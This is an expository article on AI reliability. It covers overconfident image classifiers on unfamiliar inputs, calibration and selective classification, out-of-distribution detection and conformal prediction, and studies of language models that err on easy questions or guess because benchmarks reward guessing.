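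## Image classifiers faced with unfamiliar inputs

A customer who reruns 100 old tasks after an update learns how the new version handles work that has come up before, but not how it will handle something new, such as a form in a script that no earlier customer used. Researchers have long studied this problem in image classifiers, programs that give each picture one label from a fixed list. In machine learning, an unfamiliar or "out-of-distribution" input is one unlike those that developers trained or tested the system on.

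### Confidence that grows with distance

A neural classifier computes one score for each label. A formula called softmax then turns the scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{f_l}}.$$

The classifier returns the label with the largest $p_k$, and people usually read that number as its confidence. The probabilities of the known labels sum to 1, so none is left for "none of these". A classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" has to label a toaster as one or the other.

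An image classifier's confidence can rise when it is given an unfamiliar input, such as a picture of a toaster. If confidence fell to 50% instead, the wrong label would do little harm. With two labels, confidence depends only on the difference $d$ between their scores and equals $1/(1+e^{-d})$, so a difference of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. If the scores grow in proportion to the input, multiplying every number in the input by five raises the difference to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. The apparent chance of error falls from 12% to 0.005%, although the input may no longer resemble anything in the training data.

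Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens for a large family of networks. Their units are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function, $f_k(x)=v_k\cdot x+a_k$. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it moves outwards in a straight line. The line can cross only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the confidence in the label $k$ whose score rises fastest is

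$$p_k(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}e^{-\alpha (v_k-v_l)\cdot x-(a_k-a_l)}},$$

and this approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

The fivefold example is exact only if the offsets $a_k$ are equal and the input stays in the same region. If 0.5 of the original difference of 2 came from the offsets, the new difference would be 8 and the confidence 0.9997, which is hardly better.

The theorem requires that no two labels have identical slopes $v_k$ in a region, which Hein and colleagues think is almost certain in a normally trained network. It holds for almost every direction, and only if inputs can grow without limit. A classifier that takes weights in grams comes close to meeting this last condition, since someone who enters milligrams by mistake multiplies every input by 1,000. But the brightness of a pixel has a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs. It also doesn't cover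 networks that aren't built from linear pieces, such as those that rely on attention.

Hein and colleagues therefore also tested image classifiers, amplifying images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. This typically took a factor of 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Most of the amplified images had pixel values outside the permitted range. But when the researchers forced the values back into that range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images.

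Some classifiers do become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues proved that in a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, confidence far from those examples approaches $1/K$ for each of the $K$ labels. Overconfidence is therefore a property of particular designs, including the popular ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

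A user who wants to rely on confidence needs two things from it. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. Researchers usually measure it by sorting $N$ answers into bins $B_s$ of similar confidence, and comparing the share of right answers in each bin with the average confidence there. The expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|.$$

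Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right, and another 100 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 0.075.

The second is discrimination, the ability of the score to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

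$$\text{AUC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12 P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

A classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports 0.9 for every answer has a calibration error of zero. But its AUC is 0.5, which means the score is no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Like the user of system B, its user doesn't know which results to check. A score can also rank answers perfectly and still be far too high throughout.

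The Brier score responds to both. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) explains that the score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower values are better.

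The standard remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling. Developers divide all the scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before applying softmax. They choose $T$ to fit a set of labelled cases held back from training. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves accuracy unchanged, because the label with the highest score still has the highest score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the networks of its day made fewer errors than earlier ones but were worse calibrated, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy.

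Temperature scaling can make confidence match accuracy on average for cases like the held-back ones, but it does much less for inputs far from them. With $T=2$, the confidence of 0.88 in the earlier example falls to 0.73, but the confidence of 0.99995 falls only to 0.993. The difference between the scores keeps growing with distance, so confidence still approaches 1 at any fixed temperature.

Ovadia and colleagues measured the effect of less extreme changes. They distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each, and calculated the calibration error for each of the 80 combinations. ImageNet, the second collection, has 1,000 labels.

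| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

An ensemble averages the answers of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Dropout averages many runs of one network with random parts switched off. Both methods rely on differences between answers, since networks that give the same answer for familiar images may give different answers for strange ones. The averages did better than a single corrected network, especially when the distortion was strong, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. But an ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to run as a single network.

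All the methods got worse as the distortion increased, and good calibration on ordinary test images did not usually carry over to distorted ones. When the researchers randomly replaced some of the categories in data about clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 0.097 to 0.113.

Ovadia and colleagues also ran a harder test on bacterial DNA, in which they mixed sequences from the ten classes of bacteria the classifiers had been trained on with sequences from 60 others. Of the answers the best method gave with at least 90% confidence, fewer than 65% were right.

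The networks behind these results were small by today's standards, and the percentages don't describe current products. Researchers still use the testing method, which makes the input gradually worse and checks whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

### Declining to answer

If confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, a classifier can hand its doubtful cases to a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this as adding a second function $g$ to the classifier. It equals 1 if the classifier should answer and 0 if it should abstain. In the simplest version, $g(x)=1$ whenever confidence is at least some threshold $t$. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong:

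$$\text{coverage}=E[g(x)],\qquad \text{selective error}=\frac{E[\text{error}(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

Raising the threshold usually lowers both. In this invented example, a developer tries four thresholds on 1,000 labelled images.

| Threshold | Images answered | Errors | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 750 | 15 | 2% |
| 0.98 | 500 | 3 | 0.6% |

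*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a threshold. A developer can set a maximum error rate and look for the highest coverage that meets it, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest error rate. For a maximum error rate of 2%, 0.90 seems to be the best threshold in the table.

But 15 errors in 750 gives only an estimate of the true error rate. After allowing for having tried four thresholds, the developer can be 95% sure only that the true rate is below about 3.5%. For the threshold of 0.98, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1.9%. Someone who needs a guarantee of 2% therefore has to choose 0.98 and leave half the images to people. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* frames the problem this way, with a target error rate and a permitted chance $\delta$ of exceeding it.

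The threshold can also be calculated from the costs, which gives 98% for systems A and B, but this requires calibrated confidence. If answers with a stated confidence of 98% are right only 93% of the time, and an uncaught failure costs $50, each unchecked answer costs $3.50 on average. The developer's table doesn't need calibration, because it counts actual errors at each threshold, but it does need discrimination, meaning that confidence must tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

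A classifier that can abstain degrades gracefully if it answers fewer cases as conditions worsen, such as when fog thickens in front of a camera, while the error rate among its answers stays about the same. This requires its confidence to fall when its accuracy does. The 2% guarantee covers only images drawn from the same source as the developer's 1,000.

Hein and colleagues set a threshold at which their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, it also accepted 78% of photographs of house numbers, for which it had no correct label. If 50 of every 1,000 incoming images were house numbers, the classifier would accept about 39 of them, along with about 902 familiar images. Even if it labeled every familiar image correctly, about 4% of the accepted answers would be wrong. A developer who had tested only on familiar images would have no warning of these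 errors.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One response is to add a detector that gives each input a familiarity score and rejects those that score too low. The simplest uses the highest softmax confidence. Another common one, the energy score, uses the overall size of the classifier's scores:

$$E(x)=T\log\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{f_l(x)/T}.$$

With $T=1$, scores of 3 and 1 give an energy of 3.13, while scores of 1 and −1 give 1.13. Softmax confidence is 0.88 in both cases, so the energy score can detect that scores are lower overall when softmax confidence does not. But if the first input is five times as large and its scores become 15 and 5, its energy rises to 15, so the detector would rate it as more familiar than before. Hein and colleagues concluded from their theorem that methods that use only a classifier's output can't identify such inputs.

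They changed the training instead. They trained their network on random noise as well as ordinary images, and penalised high confidence in any label for the noise. The method also searched for a small change to each noise image that made the network more confident, and penalised its confidence on the changed image. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

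| Unfamiliar images | Average confidence, ordinary training | Accepted | Average confidence, noise training | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.80 | 78.3% | 0.26 | 11.8% |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 81.8% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Photographs of 100 other kinds of object | 0.76 | 71.5% | 0.76 | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 66.7% | 0.75 | 67.7% |

Noise training did not reduce accuracy on familiar images, and it greatly improved how the network handled house numbers, which it had never seen in training. It made almost no difference for photographs that looked more like the familiar ones. This limitation matters in practice because users are much more likely to show a classifier an object outside its categories than random noise.

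Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether a method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from a training set that contains only familiar ones. They called detection learnable if some method gets arbitrarily close to the best possible result as the training set grows, whatever unfamiliar inputs turn up within a stated range of possibilities. They proved that no method can do this if the range includes every possibility.

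The main obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize apples and pears, and 10% of pears look exactly like half of all quinces, a fruit that isn't one of its categories. If 1,000 pears and 20 quinces arrive, 100 pears and 10 quinces look alike, and accepting them all as pears causes fewer errors than rejecting them all. If 1,000 quinces arrive instead of 20, 500 of them look like those 100 pears, and rejecting all the lookalikes causes fewer errors. The training photographs contain no quinces, so they can't show which policy is better.

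Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that a detector also can't learn a good ranking from familiar to unfamiliar if any kind of unfamiliar input may appear. A ranking's quality doesn't depend on how many quinces arrive, but the right ranking varies with the kind of unfamiliar input. If the unfamiliar fruit are quinces, which look like round pears, the detector should rank round pears as more suspicious than long ones. If they are long squashes, it should do the reverse. The training photographs are the same in either case, so the detector can't learn from them which ranking to use.

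Even if unfamiliar inputs never look exactly like familiar ones, they may come arbitrarily close. In that case, the usual neural networks can learn to detect them only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images technically meet the first condition. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per channel can take about $10^{7398}$ forms, so we can infer little from this about what a developer can achieve with a real training set.

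Some of the theory is more encouraging. When familiar data can come from only a limited number of sources, the 2022 paper gives an exact condition for success. One classifier must be close to the best possible on both the familiar data and every kind of unfamiliar data that could accompany it. Suitable methods can also learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if these always differ from familiar ones by at least some distance $\tau$. One method measures the distance from a new input to its nearest neighbours in the training data. With enough training examples, almost every familiar input has a neighbour closer than $\tau/2$, while no unfamiliar input has one closer than $\tau$, so a threshold between the two separates them. This method would also catch the input that someone multiplied by five, if the multiplication moved it far from the training data.

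But the developer doesn't know $\tau$, and a distance that separates house numbers from animals may not separate a wolf from a husky. Fang and colleagues leave the theory of such near cases open, and advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. The theory agrees with the noise-training results, where the method worked only on images that differed clearly from the training data.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detection works reasonably well in practice, although earlier theory was highly pessimistic. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. In learning theory, uniform learnability generally means that one amount of training data is enough for every problem in a class, while non-uniform learnability allows the amount to differ from problem to problem. Several cases that are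 impossible under the uniform requirement become possible under the weaker, non-uniform one. This helps explain why detectors often succeed, but a developer still can't tell from the theorem alone whether 10,000 images are enough for a particular problem.

A developer can control how often the classifier rejects familiar images by mistake. If the developer sets the threshold so that 5% of familiar validation images fall below it, the classifier will reject about 5% of similar images in use. This doesn't limit the share of unfamiliar images that get through, which depends on what those images are.

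### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label with a confidence score. These sets contain the right label at a guaranteed rate. "Coverage" here means that rate, not the share of cases answered.

The developer first chooses an acceptable miss rate $\varepsilon$ and collects $n$ calibration cases with known labels that played no part in training. For each case, the developer computes a strangeness score, for instance $s_i = 1-p_{y_i}(x_i)$, which is high if the classifier gave the true label a low probability. Let $q$ be the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$ when the scores run from lowest to highest. For a new input, the method returns every label whose strangeness is no higher than $q$:

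$$C(x)=\{k: 1-p_k(x)\le q\},\qquad P\bigl(y\in C(x)\bigr)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Suppose there are nine calibration cases and the acceptable miss rate is 20%. The classifier gave their true labels probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. Each case's strangeness is one minus that probability. Since $10\times0.8=8$, the cutoff is the eighth-lowest strangeness, 0.65, and the method keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.35. For a new image with probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.10 for fox, it returns "cat or dog".

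The guarantee is easy to prove. If the new case comes from the same source as the other nine, its strangeness is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth, so it falls within the first eight at least 80% of the time. The proof doesn't require the classifier to be accurate or calibrated, or the calibration set to be large. A poor classifier produces longer sets, and a set that includes every label is useless even though it is always right.

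The method requires exchangeability, meaning that the ten cases would be equally likely in any order. This assumption fails if the new case comes from a different source. For the input with a confidence of 0.99995, the method would return a single label, which a user would naturally read as certainty. If the true object isn't among the available labels, every set the method could return is wrong. When 5% of inputs are of that kind and the method covers exactly 90% of the rest, overall coverage drops to 85.5%, and users may not be able to tell from the sets.

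The exchangeability assumption can also fail when every object is familiar. As a camera lens slowly gets dirty, today's images resemble yesterday's more than those from the calibration period. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that cases arriving in a stream depend on one another in ways that violate simple versions of exchangeability.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. Coverage averages 90% if it is 95% on the common 90% of images and 45% on the rare 10%. A hospital could therefore meet its target while the prediction sets omit the right diagnosis for more than half of its patients with rare diseases. Developers can calibrate each known group separately if they have enough cases from each, but they can't do this for a group that nobody expected.

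### What a classifier needs in order to fail predictably

All these methods assume that future cases will resemble the ones used to set them up, or will differ in ways the developer foresaw. No procedure removes the need for this assumption, so the practical aim is to state it explicitly and notice when it stops being true. Pan and colleagues require any claim that an AI system is reliable to include a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence that remains valid only while those conditions hold.

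1. **A stated scope.** Users need to know which objects, cameras and conditions the classifier is for. The definition of failure should include a confident label for something outside that scope, since otherwise a test on familiar images will never count one.
2. **A confidence score that separates right from wrong answers.** If users will apply a cost rule to it, it must be calibrated too, on recent cases from the place where they will use it.
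3. **A way to decline, and someone to take the declined cases.** *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a rejection rule that keeps a system within a "safety envelope", where the estimated chance of harm stays below a limit. The people behind the rule need spare capacity. If bad weather cuts the share of cases answered from 90% to 60%, their workload quadruples just when the images are hardest to read.
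4. **A check on the input that doesn't rely only on the final scores.** Distance from the training data is one possibility, and disagreement within an ensemble is another, though each can miss inputs that look familiar.
5. **Results for named kinds of unfamiliar input.** These should include near cases as well as easy ones such as noise, and give the share that the classifier accepts. "Accepts 12% of house numbers and 71% of unlisted objects" tells a buyer far more than an average of the two.
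6. **Checks after release.** A rise in the share of declined cases is a cheap warning, but confident errors don't show up there, so someone also has to review a random sample of accepted answers. If a reviewer finds no errors in 100 of them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

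## Language models that solve hard questions and miss easy ones

The developer of an image classifier can list the objects and conditions it is for, but nobody can write such a list for a chatbot, because it accepts any question. Users tend to rely instead on how hard a question seems to them, leaving answers to easy questions unchecked and looking more closely at the rest. This works only if models get the easy questions right. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether they do.

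### How the study measured difficulty

The study covered 32 language models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. The newest, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, came out in 2023. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of their answers.

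| Task | What the model has to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within some distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's ratings |
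| Transformations | Rework a text, such as putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order | Length of the text and amount of change |

The researchers surveyed people to find which measures of difficulty best matched their expectations, and converted those measures to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 35 means that people expect the average person to fail 35% of the time. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" into "quoting" scores 50.

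The researchers asked each model every question in 15 different wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. They sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals, "I don't know" and text that doesn't address the question.

### More right answers, and more wrong ones

On nearly every task, models failed more often on questions that people find harder. But they also failed on very easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

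Larger models and those trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions, and wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance. In an invented example, an older model gets 30 questions in 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The newer model gets twice as many right, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 88% of the time, compared with 29% for the older model. Zhou and colleagues call this tendency "ultracrepidarian", an old word for people who give opinions on things they know nothing about. As questions got harder, avoidance also rarely rose as fast as errors, so users got little warning that an answer might be wrong.

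Changes in wording affected the instruction-trained models less than the raw ones, but still affected them in places. In the paper's example, a model fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds at "3913 + 92 =". Some wordings also reduced errors on hard questions while increasing them on easy ones. Someone who tests a few wordings only on hard questions and keeps the best one could therefore get more errors on easy questions.

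### Why users can't skip the easy cases

Knowing that models fail more often on hard questions doesn't tell a user which answers to leave unchecked. Suppose, as before, that a check costs $1, an uncaught failure costs $50, and checks catch every error. The user has 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones, and can choose between two hypothetical models.

| Model | Errors on easy tasks | Errors on hard tasks | Cost of checking only hard tasks | Cost of checking everything |
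|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 25 (5%) | 175 (35%) | $1,750 | $1,000 |
| D | 2 (0.4%) | 300 (60%) | $600 | $1,000 |

C makes a third fewer errors, and its errors are seven times as common on hard tasks as on easy ones. But its error rate on easy tasks is above the 2% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so the user has to check everything. D costs less to use because the user can safely leave its easy tasks unchecked.

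Zhou and colleagues measured "difficulty concordance", which is highest for a model that gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. The instruction-trained models were more accurate than the raw ones but had lower concordance.

Whether an easy class is safe to leave unchecked also depends on how much a failure costs. If an uncaught failure costs only $5, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 20%, so C's user can skip checking the easy tasks. The finding therefore matters most for work where a single mistake is expensive.

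Checking is also less effective than assumed in the table. In a second survey, people judged whether models' answers were right. They accepted too many wrong answers for checking to be a reliable safeguard, except on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are quick to verify. They could recognise hard questions but didn't reject more of the answers to them. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concludes that supervision by users is not the solution. The survey supports this for the general public, but most participants weren't experts, and a pharmacist checking a list of medicines would probably spot more errors.

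### Do the findings hold for newer models?

The study is partly out of date because it left out models that use outside tools or elaborate reasoning, both of which are now common. A model that can call a calculator doesn't need to add 100-digit numbers itself, and few people ask a chatbot to do so. The geography task may also have had few easy questions, since the paper's three examples have difficulty scores between 92 and almost 100.

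The comparison of avoidance also makes the raw models look more cautious than they were, because much of their avoidance was text that didn't answer the question. Users can see that such output is useless, though, so it does less harm than a plausible wrong answer. When instruction-trained models avoided a question, they more often said that they didn't know, which Zhou and colleagues count as progress.

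Evidence on how later models handle easy questions is mostly anecdotal. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models showed the same three problems. These hand-picked examples show that such failures still occurred, but not how often.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measures how changes in wording affect models, using a strict score called reliable@10 that counts a task only if the model succeeds on all ten closely related versions of it. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% on the ordinary score to 88.0% on the strict one, and Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. If each version had failed independently at the ordinary rate, the strict scores would have been about 66% and 16%. Failures therefore seem to cluster on particular tasks, which gives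 users some chance of learning which tasks those are.

In at least one case, a newer model has declined more questions than an older one, reversing the earlier pattern. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined many more questions and made far fewer errors, although o4-mini still answered slightly more questions correctly.

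### What people infer from one answer

Most users try a few questions and use the answers to predict where else a language model will do well, without ever seeing a difficulty score. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences in a survey that produced 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate.

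For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs where a change was more likely. They then trained a small language model called BERT to predict when people would change their estimate. The predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colours hardly affected the forecast for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer did, much as people lose trust in an aid after it makes errors on easy tasks.

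Language models often fail on questions that people expect them to answer correctly. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out an economic quantity called the marginal propensity to consume but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of the players in one football puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would also get the other question right.

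A stronger model can therefore give worse results in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. He correctly concludes that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, gives it those 100 questions and gets no errors. After seeing the stronger model succeed at multivariable calculus, he gives it all 300 questions and gets 100 wrong answers. He also gets 100 more right answers than he got from the weaker model, so the stronger model is worse for him only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

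To look for this effect in eight real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's results. If $b$ is the expected chance of success, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a question scores

$$y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b).$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the model's errors. Each value of $\alpha$ represents a user who relies on a model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for a user with a threshold of 50% and the worst (0.379) for a user with a threshold of 99%.

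The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. At 99%, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, they came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the expectations came from BERT. Because errors carry so much weight, these scores mean that people would expect any of the models to succeed on a little over 60% of the questions it gets wrong. A user who insists on 99% wouldn't act on an expectation of 60%. The data are better evidence that people can't foresee any of these models' errors than that stronger models are harder to judge.

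### Why a guess scores better than silence

Users would have less need to predict a model's errors if it declined questions it was likely to get wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests discourage this because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing on all of them will on average earn 20 points and produce 80 wrong answers, while declining them all will earn nothing.

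Now suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points. With a chance $p$ of being right, guessing beats silence only if

$$p-L(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. A guess at 20% confidence loses 0.6 points on average. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave only partial credit.

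"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces false statements to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The proof uses the model to classify statements, counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a set probability. Half the statements tested are true and half are random false ones. If the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated and false statements greatly outnumber true ones, its error rate when it writes must be at least about twice its error rate on this test. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't distinguish it from the 364 wrong dates, so it is bound to classify those dates badly. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

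This gives users a rough way to foresee some errors, since models are more likely to get one-off details wrong than facts that appear everywhere, such as the names of capital cities. But it doesn't explain every easy mistake. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three every time. They attribute such errors to a poor model of the task, not to missing facts. The bound also applies only before developers train the model further. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that false answers are avoidable because models can abstain, even though some questions will always be unanswerable.

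Tests that reward guesses give developers who want to top a ranking a reason not to train more cautious models, but this incentive does not establish that test scores caused the guessing. Developers can still train a more cautious model and accept slightly lower accuracy, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini, which it released while most tests still rewarded guesses.

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline when it isn't. In a 2026 paper, they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer would have reason to leave it out. When the instructions stated how abstaining would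 be scored, the safeguard improved the results of all four models.

The models abstained more often when the penalty was higher, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. By the formula above, fewer than 75% of their answers were right when they were told to answer only if at least 75% confident, and fewer than 90% were right when the threshold was 90%. Users can't yet assume that telling a model to answer only when it is sure will produce the error rate they asked for.

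Developers can also reward a model for declining to answer during training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) does this with small Qwen3 models, using a fixed reward such as 0.4 for falling back instead of answering. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, answering has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than 40% confident. The paper compares this with RLCR, which rewards a combination of accuracy and a good Brier score, a measure of how closely stated confidence matches actual results. In one RLCR run on competition mathematics, the Brier score generally improved throughout training while accuracy peaked early and then fell, which suggests that better-stated confidence can come at the expense of right answers.

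### Predicting success from outside the model

All these remedies rely on the model to recognise where it is likely to fail. Researchers in the Predictable AI research programme, several of whom worked on the 2024 study, treat forecasting success as a separate problem. One of their tools is the assessor, a second program that predicts whether the model will succeed at a task before the model runs. To build one, researchers run a model on many tasks with known answers, record which it gets right, and train the assessor to predict those results from the tasks alone. If the assessor then finds that the model is likely to fail a task, it can send the task to a person or another model.

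Assessors usually predict poorly on new kinds of task, and their forecasts are hard to explain. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to fix both problems by describing tasks in terms that people understand. They wrote 18 scales for what a task demands, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, fields of knowledge such as natural science, and features such as how unusual the task is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

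Researchers can measure a model's level on each ability scale by running it on tasks with known demands and seeing how its success falls as each demand rises. In the paper's example, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The forecast is that the model will fail, because the task demands level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2. An average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME, can't support this kind of forecast.

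The scales also separate real difficulty from features of the test. If a question contains ten simple sums and all ten must be right, a model that gets 99% of such sums right will pass only about 90% of the time, although the arithmetic is no harder. A question with four options is easier to pass, because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore record the abilities a task needs separately from its volume and how hard it is to guess.

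A language model rated each of the 16,108 questions on 18 scales, and the researchers checked that its ratings agreed with people's. They then built assessors for 15 language models. Assessors that used the demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than those that worked directly from the text, and the advantage was greatest on new tasks and new benchmarks. Other researchers have since reused the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings on 16 dimensions to choose small sets of test questions, which saves computation.

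An assessor that outperforms others may still not be good enough to rely on. Its forecasts must also separate successes from failures, as a useful confidence score does. The error rate among the tasks it marks as safe is what matters to the user.

Suppose an assessor marks 500 of 1,000 tasks as safe, and the model gets 99% of those right. At the earlier prices, the user pays $500 to check the rest and loses $250 on five uncaught errors. The total is $750, which is cheaper than checking everything for $1,000. If the new tasks differ from those the assessor learnt from, and the model gets only 96% of the "safe" ones right, the user loses $1,000 on 20 errors, and the total rises to $1,500. The user would have to check about 150 of the safe tasks at random and find no errors to be 95% confident that their error rate is below 2%, and would have to repeat the check whenever the model changed or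 a new kind of work came in.

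## Measuring the reliability of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's booking system, and it can spend money or delete files along the way. Forecasts about single answers don't cover this kind of work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a single success rate is a poor basis for relying on an agent. In their view, a system that fails in known ways is often better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

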